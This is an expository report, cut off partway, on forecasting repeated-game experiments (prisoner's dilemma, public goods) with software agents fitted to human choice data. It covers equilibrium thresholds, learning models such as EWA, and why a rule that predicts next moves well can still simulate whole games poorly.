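# Simulating repeated-game experiments with agents fitted to human choices

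## Repeated games in the laboratory, and the idea of simulating them

In a repeated game, the same people face the same decision several times, and each person's earnings depend on what the others choose. Researchers have run such games as experiments since the 1950s. Today they typically seat students at computers, explain the rules, let them play one another anonymously and pay them according to the result. The records of these experiments now hold hundreds of thousands of individual choices. Over the past two decades, several research groups have fitted decision rules to these choices. A decision rule is a function from what a player has seen so far to the probability of each next action. The groups then have a population of software agents use the rule to play games that researchers have not yet tested with people, hoping to predict how an experiment would turn out before anyone runs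 it.

### Two games

Most of this work concerns one of two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R. If both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation payoff T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and experimenters usually add that 2R > T + S, so that a pair cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. The usual textbook numbers, which also appear in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these numbers, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather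 than 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating.

Experiments differ in currency and stakes, so researchers who compare them rescale the payoffs. They subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual cooperation is then worth 1, mutual defection is worth 0, and two numbers describe everything else:

*g* = (T − R)/(R − P)

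*l* = (P − S)/(R − P)

Here *g* is the gain from defecting rather than cooperating against a cooperator, and *l* is the loss from cooperating rather than defecting against a defector. A lone defector earns 1 + *g* and a lone cooperator earns −*l*. The textbook numbers give *g* = 1 and *l* = 0.5. The rescaling assumes that people respond only to the relative sizes of the payoffs. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) tested this assumption in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey that pools the raw data of 15 papers. They added each experiment's scaling factors to their regressions and found that the factors had no significant effect on cooperation.

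The linear public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each of *n* players receives an endowment *e* and decides how much of it, *c*, to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor *a* and shares it equally, whoever contributed. In the notation of Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, a player's payoff is

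*e* − *c* + (*a*/*n*) × (sum of all contributions).

The ratio *a*/*n* is the marginal per capita return, the amount a player gets back from each point contributed. When *a* lies between 1 and *n*, this return is below 1, so a player loses by contributing but the group gains. Suppose four players have 20 points each and the return is 0.4. If all of them contribute everything, each earns 32 points; if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything earns 44, and one who contributes everything alone earns 8. The payoffs 44, 32, 20 and 8 have the same ranking as T, R, P and S.

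### Repetition, and some vocabulary

An experimenter can repeat a game for a fixed number of rounds, as Suri and Watts did with ten rounds of their public goods game, or can end it at random. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the second method in 1978. After each round, a random draw decides whether there will be another. The chance of another round, which the players know, is called the continuation probability and written δ (delta). On average a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or two rounds at δ = 0.5, four at 0.75 and ten at 0.9. Since players never know which round will be the last, future rounds always matter to them, and matter more when δ is higher.

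In this report, a *design*, or treatment, is a full specification of an experimental game's payoffs, length, group size, information and rules. A *supergame* is one complete repeated game against the same partner. A *session* is one sitting of an experiment, in which a fixed group of participants plays one design, usually for many supergames.

The experiment of Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, illustrates the scale. They fixed T at 50 points, P at 25 and S at 12, and combined three values of R (32, 40 and 48) with two of δ (0.5 and 0.75), giving six designs. They ran three sessions of each design, with 12 to 20 New York University undergraduates per session. The computer formed new pairs after each supergame, and the session ended when the first supergame to run past 50 minutes was over. Each participant played between 23 and 77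 supergames, and the longest supergame lasted 23 rounds.

### Why theory leaves the answer open

Game theorists analyze such situations by looking for equilibria. A strategy is a complete plan, covering the first round and every history that might follow. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could earn more by switching strategies while the other player keeps theirs. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect if this also holds after every possible history, including those that the two strategies would never produce. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. In a single prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In theory, players also defect in every round when the game is repeated a fixed and commonly known number of times. Both defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. They then have no future cooperation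 to protect in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A random ending removes the last round from which the argument starts. Always defecting is still an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates with a constant defector merely loses *l*. But consider the strategy known as Grim: cooperate at first, go on cooperating as long as nobody has defected, and after any defection defect for good. Against a Grim player, someone who keeps cooperating earns 1 in every round, for an expected total of

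1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Someone who defects earns 1 + *g* once. After that the partner defects forever, the best reply is to defect too, and all later rounds bring 0. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + *g*, which rearranges to

δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*).

This is the first threshold. Grim punishes defection as harshly as possible, so if Grim cannot sustain mutual cooperation, no other strategy can. The punishment is also credible, since mutual defection is itself an equilibrium.

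Above the threshold, the game has many equilibria, including Grim against Grim, permanent defection and a great many patterns in between. By a general result called the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can support any average payoff that the game makes possible and that gives each player at least what he or she could secure alone. The economist Jean Tirole called this "an embarrassment of riches". It matters in practice because most laboratory designs lie above the threshold. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, assembled 161 sessions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in 141 of them cooperation and defection were both possible in equilibrium. Applied economists often assume that players will settle on the most cooperative equilibrium available, but participants in experiments frequently do not.

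The first threshold also omits something. The loss *l* appears nowhere in it, because in equilibrium each player is certain of the other's plan. Real participants meet a stranger and have to guess. Economists have borrowed a way of dealing with this from the study of coordination games, where John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined a strategy as risk-dominant if it is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either of two strategies. Suppose, then, that the stranger plays Grim with probability one half and always defects with probability one half. A player who chooses Grim expects

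½ × 1/(1 − δ) + ½ × (−*l*),

and one who always defects expects ½ × (1 + *g*). Grim does better when 1/(1 − δ) exceeds 1 + *g* + *l*, which gives the second threshold:

δ > (*g* + *l*)/(1 + *g* + *l*).

Since *l* is positive, this threshold is always higher than the first. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed a stricter critical value of this kind on the basis of a set of axioms and tested it in the laboratory. The distance between a design's continuation probability and the second threshold is the risk-dominance gap, or Delta-RD:

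Delta-RD = δ − (*g* + *l*)/(1 + *g* + *l*).

Cooperating is the safer choice against an unknown partner if the gap is positive, and defecting is safer if it is negative. The measure assumes that half of all people play Grim and the other half always defect. This is not realistic, but Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder note that the assumption only explains how the measure is defined. The values for the six designs of the 2011 experiment are as follows.

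| R | *g* | *l* | Cooperation sustainable from δ = | Risk-dominant above δ = | Delta-RD at δ = 0.5 | Delta-RD at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.14 |
| 48 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Delta-RD is convenient but somewhat arbitrary. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out in their survey that it measures distance to the threshold only along δ, and that ranking designs by their distance in *g* or *l* could give a different order. Their alternative measure is the minimum probability a player must assign to the partner playing Grim for cooperation to be worthwhile. This probability is exactly one half where Delta-RD is zero, so the two measures agree on which designs favour cooperation but can disagree on how strongly.

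If P is raised from 1 to 2 in the textbook payoffs, so that T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, then *g* = *l* = 2. Cooperation is sustainable from δ = 2/3, or about 0.67, and risk-dominant above δ = 4/5. Suppose δ = 0.8, and normalize payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0. Two Grim players then expect 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 each. A constant defector gets 3 from a Grim player, who loses 2, and two constant defectors get 0. Against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy, Grim yields (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 and constant defection yields (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so Delta-RD is 0.

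By the first threshold people could cooperate in this game, and by the second it is a toss-up, but neither threshold predicts how often they would. The experiments listed in the 2016 survey include *g* = *l* = 2 with δ at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, but not at 0.8. Cooperation rates tend to rise with Delta-RD, but they can differ a good deal between designs with similar values of it.

### The proposal

The simulators' answer to such a question has four steps.

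1. Collect the choices that individual people made in past experiments, round by round, along with the design that each of them was playing.
2. Fit decision rules to those choices.
3. Give the rules to software agents, put the agents into the new design and let them play it from start to finish, each reacting to the simulated moves of the others. Do this many times, and record how often they cooperate.
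4. Compare the result with what people do in the same design.

Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, carried out the whole sequence for the prisoner's dilemma. They pooled 168,386 choices from thirty designs, fitted their rule to twenty-nine of them, and simulated the thirtieth from its description, "without any behavioral data from that experiment". They repeated this until every design had been left out. Their fourth step therefore used existing human data that they had withheld from the fitting. Cotla (2016), in *Social Preferences, Learning, and the Dynamics of Cooperation in Networked Societies*, a dissertation on public goods games, did something more demanding: he used the agents to make new predictions and then ran new experiments to test them. The latest versions replace the fitted formula with a language model. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing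 Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, prompt one with descriptions drawn from earlier experiments and test it on new participants in new designs.

The third step needs a simulation because the players' choices affect one another. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model, a participant whose early partners happen to defect earns little from cooperating and becomes less likely to try it again, which changes what later partners experience. The economists have no formula for deriving the average cooperation rate from the fitted rule, so they simulate whole sessions to obtain it.

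A program of this kind is an agent-based model. It consists of a set of agents, a rule that makes each agent's behaviour depend on the others, and some arrangement of who meets whom. Social scientists have long used such models, for instance to study how neighbourhoods become segregated. Traditionally they chose rules that seemed plausible and treated the results as thought experiments. Wunder, Suri and Watts (2013), in *Empirical Agent Based Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, objected that a seemingly harmless assumption can be wrong and strongly affect the outcome. They proposed "empirical" agent-based models, in which researchers fit and test the rules on data from human participants before exploring conditions outside the original experiments.

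### Why researchers want it to work

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and each one tests only a few designs. The 2011 experiment ran from July 2005 to March 2006 to test six designs, and its 266 students earned an average of $25.95, or about $6,900 in all. Recruiting participants online is cheaper, but Suri and Watts needed 24 people online at the same time for each game. When they only advertised the task, those already waiting gave up before all the places were filled.

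Budget limited even the largest effort so far. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the public goods game, including group size, the number of rounds, the marginal per capita return, and whether players could chat with, reward or punish one another. They recruited 7,100 participants, who made 147,618 decisions in 360 designs. For the first wave they planned 256 combinations of features, each to run once with punishment and once without, but they stopped at the 181st when the budget ran out. They also discarded 84 of 836 games because too few players turned up at the start. Eight of the 14 features are either-or choices, which together with 19 possible group sizes and 30 possible lengths give almost 146,000 combinations, before anyone sets the return or the cost of punishing. The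 360 designs amount to about a quarter of one per cent of that number.

A researcher also cannot safely fill the gaps by assuming that similar designs give similar results. Alsobay and colleagues found that allowing punishment raised a group's efficiency, a measure of its net earnings, by as much as 43% or cut it by as much as 44%, depending on the design's other features. This variation is the best argument for wanting a simulator, but also a reason to doubt one fitted to only a few designs.

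Once the rules exist, simulating further designs takes almost no extra work. Nay and Vorobeychik simulated thousands of prisoner's dilemmas to rank the features that favour cooperation. Wunder and colleagues took agents fitted to groups of 24 people and placed them in networks of up to 2,400, a size they chose because no laboratory could study it. The fourth step was therefore impossible for those networks, and the only evidence for the result is how well the agents had done in games that people did play.

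## What a fitted decision rule is

An agent's decision rule determines everything it does in a simulated experiment, so the forecast can be no better than the rule. Whoever builds a rule has to choose its inputs, functional form and random component. The inputs are the facts that may affect the next action, such as the partner's last move, the player's earnings so far, the payoffs or the round number. The functional form turns these facts into a tendency towards each action. The random component determines how often actual choices depart from that tendency, and it is needed because no known formula predicts every human choice correctly.

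The random component may decide the result. Nay and Gilligan (2016), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models*, pooled 135,388 choices from five earlier papers on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used 80% of those choices to run a search algorithm for the machine with two internal states that best reproduced them. The selected machine cooperates in the first round, and afterwards cooperates only if both players did so in the round before. It correctly predicted 82% of the remaining choices, compared with 77% for tit-for-tat (copy the partner's last move) and 72% for Grim.

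Two agents who follow this rule exactly cooperate in every round. If each instead departs from the rule at random in 18% of rounds, mutual cooperation continues from one round to the next with probability 0.82², or about 0.67. Once it breaks down, it returns only if both agents err in the same round, which has probability 0.18², or about 0.03. In the long run, both cooperate in 9% of rounds, and each agent cooperates about 24% of the time. Adding random errors therefore lowers the forecast cooperation rate from 100% to 24%, even with the same inputs and functional form. Human errors are probably not spread so evenly, which is a good reason to estimate the random component along with the rest of the rule.

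### Rules without memory, and rules that learn

The simplest rules use only the last round. In a prisoner's dilemma, a researcher can run a logistic regression, which estimates

P(cooperate) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)),

where *z* adds up a constant, one coefficient for the player's own last move, one for the partner's, and one for the combination of the two. Four coefficients are just enough to reproduce the cooperation rate after each of the four possible last rounds. The result is a memory-one rule, meaning a decision rule that depends only on what both players did in the previous round. Unless payoffs and the continuation probability also enter the formula, agents with such a rule will play every design alike. They also never learn: an agent whose last ten partners exploited it responds to the previous round exactly as a beginner would.

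Learning rules keep a running score, or attraction, for each action. *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2000) tests a reinforcement model in which a player adds each payoff to the score of the action that earned it and chooses actions in proportion to their scores. The player needs to know only his or her own earnings. In belief-learning models, a player instead uses the partner's past moves to estimate what the partner will do next, and favours the action with the highest expected payoff. If all past moves count equally, the model is fictitious play, and if only the latest one counts, it is Cournot learning.

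Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two approaches in a single formula, experience-weighted attraction or EWA. After each round *t* the player updates an experience weight *N* and the attraction *A* of every action *j*:

*N*(*t*) = ρ*N*(*t*−1) + 1

*A*(*j*, *t*) = (φ*N*(*t*−1)*A*(*j*, *t*−1) + *m* × π(*j*, *t*)) / *N*(*t*)

Here π(*j*, *t*) is what action *j* earned in round *t*, or would have earned against the partner's actual move. The multiplier *m* is 1 for the action taken and *w* for any other. A logit rule then converts attractions into probabilities:

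P(*j*, *t*+1) = exp(λ*A*(*j*, *t*)) / (the sum of exp(λ*A*) over all actions)

The parameters have the following meanings.

- *w* is the weight on forgone payoffs, between 0 and 1. Economists usually write it δ, but that letter already stands for the continuation probability.
- φ (phi) sets how much of the old attraction survives. At 1 the player forgets nothing, and at 0 only the latest round counts.
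- ρ (rho) sets how fast experience accumulates. If it is 0, payoffs pile up in the attractions. If it equals φ, attractions are weighted averages of payoffs and stay on the same scale as the payoffs themselves.
- λ (lambda) is the random component. At 0 the player picks at random, and as it grows the player almost always takes the action with the highest attraction.

The starting values of *N* and *A* represent whatever experience or expectations the player has before the game. The formula reduces to reinforcement learning when *w* and ρ are both 0, and to belief learning when *w* = 1 and ρ = φ. Camerer and Ho estimated *w* at around 0.5 and φ at around 1, with ρ anywhere between 0 and φ. Later papers, including *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), often use κ (kappa) in place of ρ, with ρ = φ(1 − κ).

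### One round by hand

Suppose a player faces the textbook payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with *N* = 1 and an attraction of 2 for each action. The parameters are *w* = 0.5, φ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The player and the partner both cooperate.

The new experience weight is 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5. Cooperation earned 3, so its attraction becomes (0.9 × 1 × 2 + 3)/1.5 = 3.2. Defection would have earned 5, which is weighted by half, so its attraction becomes (1.8 + 2.5)/1.5 = 2.87. The difference is 0.33, so the probability of cooperating again is 1/(1 + exp(−0.33)), or 58%. If the partner had defected, cooperation would have earned 0 and defection 1, and the probability would be 42%.

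After a round of mutual cooperation, a player who puts no weight on forgone payoffs (*w* = 0) cooperates again with probability 88%, because the 5 points they could have earned by defecting don't affect their next choice. A player with *w* = 1 does so with probability 21%. Mutual cooperation shifts players toward cooperation when *w* is below R/T = 0.6 and toward defection when it is above.

That threshold depends on the payoff units. After the usual rescaling, which sets R to 1 and P to 0, T is 2 and the threshold falls to 0.5. A player with *w* = 0.55 would learn to cooperate on one scale and to defect on the other. So such a rule needs a fixed payoff scale before it can be applied to a different design. For this reason, Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, converted all payoffs to dollars.

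### Fewer parameters, longer plans

Critics objected that EWA had too many free parameters. Camerer and colleagues replied with a self-tuning version, also known as functional EWA or fEWA, in which formulas replace most of them and only λ remains to be estimated. The best-known formula sets φ according to how surprising the partner's latest move is. For each possible move, the player takes the share of rounds so far, including the latest, in which the partner made that move, subtracts 1 if it is the latest move, and squares the result. The sum of these squares is the surprise index, which lies between 0 and 2, and φ is 1 minus half of it. If a partner cooperates nine times and then defects, the index is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62, so φ is 0.19 and the player discounts earlier rounds heavily. Camerer and colleagues also blend φ with a starting value of 0.5, which mainly affects the first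 few rounds and here raises φ to 0.22.

The weight on forgone payoffs also becomes a formula. *Learning with repeated-game strategies* (Ioannou and Romero, 2014) describes a version in which an action not taken gets full weight if it would have earned at least as much as the action taken, and no weight otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection always earns more within a round, so a cooperator's forgone payoff always counts in full and a defector's never counts. With the textbook payoffs, an agent that starts indifferent will therefore never come to prefer cooperation, whatever the continuation probability.

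People do sustain cooperation, and the usual explanation is that they learn about plans such as Grim rather than about single moves. Ioannou and Romero therefore let agents choose among whole strategies and update the attractions only after a block of rounds. In their simulations most pairs ended up cooperating, and Grim was the most frequent strategy. But some pairs took more than 30,000 rounds to settle, far more than a laboratory session can hold.

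Case-based agents rely on memories of similar situations instead of attractions. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1995 that people decide this way, judging each action by whether its past results were better or worse than they had hoped. The agent subtracts an aspiration level from each remembered result, weights the difference by the similarity of the situation, and favours the action with the highest total. Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, built such agents for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best-fitting aspiration level lay between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, as if people hoped for cooperation but did not count on it.

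A neural network leaves the functional form almost entirely to the data. Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, trained networks to predict the next move from both players' moves in the previous 20 rounds. They used twelve games with two players and two actions each, training on eleven and testing on the twelfth. One of their networks has two layers of 512 units, so there are 262,144 weights between those layers, more than the 155,520 human actions in the data set. The networks still predicted moves in the unseen game better than the learning models did. Adding the payoffs to the input helped when the history was short and made no difference when it was long. This works well for predicting the next move of a person whose last 20 moves are recorded, but a simulated game begins with no history, and designs differ mostly in their payoffs.

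### Fitted to whom?

Nearly all these researchers say that they fit their rules to individual choices, but the phrase covers quite different procedures.

Nay and Gilligan estimated one rule from all the players' choices pooled together. Their machine can be written in ten binary digits, so they had 108,305 choices to pick among 1,024 candidates, and there is little danger of overfitting. The rule may still not describe any individual player. If half of the players copy their partner's last move and the other half always cooperate, the pooled rule will give a 50% chance of cooperating after a partner's defection, although the first half never cooperate then and the second half always do. The effective sample is also smaller than 108,305, because the choices came from only some hundreds of people, and each person's choices resemble one another.

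Nyarko and Schotter fitted a separate rule to each person. They complained that economists "too often aggregate the data" when testing theories about individuals. In one of their experiments, 28 students each played a simple game of pure conflict 60 times against the same opponent. The EWA model needs six parameters for such a game, which is a lot to estimate from 60 two-way choices. For most students, the predictions of EWA and reinforcement learning stayed nearly constant while the actual choices jumped back and forth. A belief model did better than EWA for 22 of the 28 students and better than reinforcement learning for 20, but it relied on what the students said each round about the opponent's next move. Simulated agents provide no such reports, so to use this rule in a game that nobody has played, a researcher would first need another rule for how beliefs arise.

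Fitting a separate rule to each person has a further difficulty in repeated dilemmas. If two players always cooperate, their choices don't show how either would respond to a defection. Nay and Gilligan make the same point about pairs of tit-for-tat players, who repeat their opening moves forever unless one of them makes a mistake. Even a perfect set of personal rules describes only the people who took part, so anyone simulating a new group still has to decide which rules its members will follow. Ho, Camerer and Wang (2008), among others, nevertheless estimated EWA separately for each person in *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information* to study how much people differ.

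Guilfoos and Pape simulated individual agents, each with a memory and an aspiration, but fitted them to the group's overall cooperation over time in an earlier experiment by Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari. They adjusted the parameters until the simulated group resembled the real one, so the effective sample size is the number of points on the group's curve, regardless of how many people took part. Their model fitted that curve better than the existing regression, and it implies that cooperation would start to rise if the game went on longer. However, an accurate curve is weak evidence about individuals, because very different individuals can produce the same average.

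### Estimating the parameters

Most researchers fit the parameters by maximum likelihood. For given parameter values, the rule assigns a probability to each choice a person made, and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities. If the rule gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to three recorded choices, the likelihood would be 0.336, compared with 0.125 for a coin toss. In practice, researchers use a computer to search for the parameter values that maximize the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. To check for overfitting, Camerer and colleagues estimated λ on the first 70% of participants and used that value to forecast the choices of the other 30%.

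This calculation gives the rule the real history at every step. The alternative, matching simulated paths, is to choose parameter values, let the agents play the whole game many times, measure the distance between the simulated and observed averages, adjust the values and repeat. Guilfoos and Pape use a method of this kind. Camerer and colleagues tried both methods and reached the same conclusions. They defend likelihood by pointing out, correctly, that a model can reproduce overall frequencies while getting wrong how people respond to what has just happened. But the purpose of a simulation here is to forecast an overall frequency, and a good likelihood does not guarantee a good forecast.

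### Rules that the data cannot tell apart

Data on choices may not be enough to identify the rule that produced them. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, generated artificial data from known learning rules and applied four of the econometric methods that researchers use on human data. All four had difficulty identifying the rule that had produced the choices. In *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon adds that the usual tests have little power to reject wrong models, and that participants in a new experiment seemed to change their rules as they went along, so there may be no single rule to identify.

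Part of the reason is that the theories overlap. Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, found that the two types of model made qualitatively similar predictions for his experiments. Noise also contributes. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) simulated repeated choices between uncertain options, and when the choices were noisy enough, a rival model best accounted for data that a learning model had generated, whatever the learning rate. Testing on new choices does not always solve the problem either, since in a small recovery exercise in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), the model that scored best on held-out choices was not always the one that had generated them.

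A researcher can instead look for a design that distinguishes between the candidate rules. *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2018) considers four models of one game, including an equilibrium model, fictitious play and reinforcement learning, and proposes running the version of the game for which their predictions differ most. But a simulator fitted to the old data cannot be trusted for such a design, because its forecast depends on which of the well-fitting rules it uses.

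### The case of 237 public goods games

The best-documented dispute of this kind is over why people contribute less as a public goods game goes on. According to the conditional cooperation account, many people are willing to give if others do, but prefer to give slightly less than the others. When they meet free riders, they lower their expectations and cut back. According to the payoff-based account, people misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn from their own earnings that contributing costs them money.

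Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected 237 standard games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. On average, people started by contributing 49% of their endowment, and contributions fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. An agent that always gives 95% of what the others gave in the last round can reproduce this decline, going from 49% to about 46.5% in one step, and so can a payoff-based learner with a suitably chosen learning speed.

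The accounts part company when the design changes. A player can only learn from earnings if the cost of contributing shows up in them, and other people's contributions tend to drown it out. Burton-Chellew and West measured this with an index of influence. For a group of *n* players with a marginal per capita return *r* below 1, it is

influence = (1 − *r*) / ((1 − *r*) + *r*(*n* − 1)).

The numerator is what a player loses by contributing everything, and the other term in the denominator is the most that the other players can give them. In a group of three with a return of 0.4, influence is 43%. It falls to 12% with twelve players at the same return, and to 11% with three players and a return of 0.8. Payoff-based learners should therefore cut their contributions faster in small groups and at low returns. The simplest form of conditional cooperation implies no such difference, because matching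 other people's contributions works the same way at any group size.

In the 237 games, contributions fell faster where influence was higher. The effect was weaker where players could see each other's earnings, which makes sense if they can learn from one another that low contributors do better. Burton-Chellew and West also examined ten games with a return above 1, in which contributing everything is best for both the player and the group. People started at about 66%, which is hard to explain if they were altruists, and moved upwards, faster where influence was greater.

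They also ran an experiment in which 216 participants put coins into a "black box" for 16 rounds without knowing that other people's inputs affected what came out, so nobody could be cooperating in any meaningful sense. With influence at 43%, average inputs fell from 46% to 15%, while in the two low-influence conditions they ended just above 50%. So people who learn only from their own payoffs can produce the familiar decline, at a speed that depends on the design. An earlier experiment, in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, did find learning in groups of twelve and at a return of 0.8, which suggests that low influence slows learning without stopping it.

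The evidence against conditional cooperation is not conclusive. Studies that ask people what they would give for each possible contribution by the others have classed only 4–10% of participants as confused, compared with about half in early work. The 237 games provide only group averages, and Burton-Chellew and West fitted regressions to the speed of decline rather than a rule to each person. Their comparison also assumes that the mix of cooperators and free riders is the same in every design, which would be wrong if a high return attracts more cooperators. They did test several versions in which cooperators are more patient when contributing does more good, but all of them fitted worse. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, had already compared rival rules on individual behaviour, and a rule that tries to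 increase personal income performed best there too.

Suppose a researcher has data only from groups of four with a return of 0.4, where influence is 33%, and wants to forecast groups of forty with the same return, where influence is under 4%. Agents that give 95% of what the others gave will reduce their contributions as quickly as before, but if the black-box results carry over, agents that learn from their own payoffs will have barely begun to reduce theirs after 16 rounds. Both sets of agents may fit the groups of four equally well.

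## Predicting the next move and simulating the whole game

Researchers test a fitted rule by next-move prediction or by whole-game simulation, and a rule can pass either test and fail the other. In next-move prediction, they give the rule the real history before each round and compare its forecast with what the person did, so a wrong forecast doesn't affect later ones. In a whole-game simulation, the agents receive only the experiment's design and react to one another's simulated moves, so an error in round 3 becomes part of the history in round 4.

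### A rule that is right 98% of the time

Suppose 100 people play a game for 20 rounds. In the first round 60 of them cooperate, and the number falls steadily to 30 in the last as 30 people switch permanently to defecting. The other 70 never change. The rule "repeat your last move" makes 1,900 predictions, one for each person in each round after the first. It is wrong only for the 30 switches, so it is right 98.4% of the time. But if 60 simulated cooperators and 40 simulated defectors follow the rule, none of them ever switches, and cooperation is still at 60% in round 20.

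Adding a random component does not by itself solve the problem. If agents depart from their last move 1.6% of the time, as people did, defectors switch to cooperation at the same rate as cooperators switch to defection, and simulated cooperation ends at about 55%. The forecast improves a lot only if the two kinds of switch have separate probabilities. In the data, people who had just cooperated defected next 3.4% of the time, and defectors never went back to cooperating. Agents with these probabilities end at 31% cooperation, which is almost exactly right.

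Both versions always give repeating the last move a higher probability than switching, so they make the same predictions and are both correct 98.4% of the time. The better version has only a slightly higher likelihood. The typical probability it assigns to a real choice is 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for the other version.

A model can also predict individual moves poorly and still reproduce the group's average behavior. If half of all players always cooperate and the other half always defect, a coin toss predicts a person's next move correctly only half the time, but a population of coin-tossing agents will match the average cooperation rate.

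Psychologists have found the same problem in models of individual learning. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, distinguish a model's predictive performance from its generative performance, its ability to produce the behaviour by itself. They compare the repetition rule to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which is right more often than chance but useless for simulating the weather without past observations. They generated artificial choices in a task where one symbol is rewarded 80% of the time and another 20%, and these rates swap after 15 trials. The repetition rule ignores rewards, but it fitted these choices better than a rule that responds to wins and losses. When they ran it on its own, it did not follow the swap.

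Palminteri and colleagues conclude that researchers should reject a model that cannot reproduce the effect they are studying, even if it fits the data better than its rivals. Up to 82% of the modelling studies they surveyed reported no simulations. Their test is easier than forecasting a new experiment because they simulate the same task they fitted the model to.

Training on a large amount of data does not remove the difference between predicting the next move and simulating the whole game. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) examined Centaur, a language model trained further on human data from 160 experiments. In a similar reversal task, Centaur predicted an artificial learner's next choice better than its base model did. But when it had to react to its own choices, it adapted less well than the base model, and in some runs it never switched. In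 a second task, Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a model designed for that task, but its own choices differed substantially from people's.

### How errors build up

In computer science, behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a machine to copy an expert, for instance in driving or robotics. The learner's small mistakes take it into situations that the expert rarely or never met, where it has little data and so makes more mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as covariate shift with compounding errors.

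If a rule errs with probability 2% in each round of a 20-round game, it makes 0.4 errors on average when the researcher restores the real history after each round. In the worst case, where one error makes every later round wrong too, an average of 3.7 rounds go wrong. While errors are rare, this worst-case average grows roughly with the square of the game's length. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives the same limit for settings with a finite set of actions, and mentions a 2024 result that training with a different measure of error can remove the dependence on length.

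A simulated experiment is usually less fragile than this, because it is meant to forecast an average, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. But errors don't cancel when they lean one way, and in a game each agent also responds to the other's errors. The damage can be large, as with the two agents in the previous section, who cooperated only 24% of the time because they departed from their rule in 18% of rounds.

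A common remedy in imitation learning, DAgger (dataset aggregation), is to ask the expert what they would do in the situations the learner has reached. An economist would have to bring people back to the laboratory to do this.

### Thirty designs, two regressions

Nay and Vorobeychik ran both tests with the same data and rule. The data came from eight papers and covered thirty designs, in which average cooperation ranged from 10% to 78%. Games ended at random in some designs and after a fixed number of rounds in others. In two designs the payoffs were partly random, in five the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, and in four the players acted in nearly continuous time.

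They described the payoffs with two numbers:

*r*₁ = (R − P)/(T − S)

*r*₂ = (R − S)/(T − S)

The textbook payoffs give *r*₁ = 0.4 and *r*₂ = 0.6. In the notation of the first section, *r*₁ equals 1/(1 + *g* + *l*), so the threshold for risk dominance is 1 − *r*₁ and Delta-RD is δ + *r*₁ − 1, which does not depend on *r*₂. For games of fixed length, δ was chosen so that 1/(1 − δ) equals the number of rounds.

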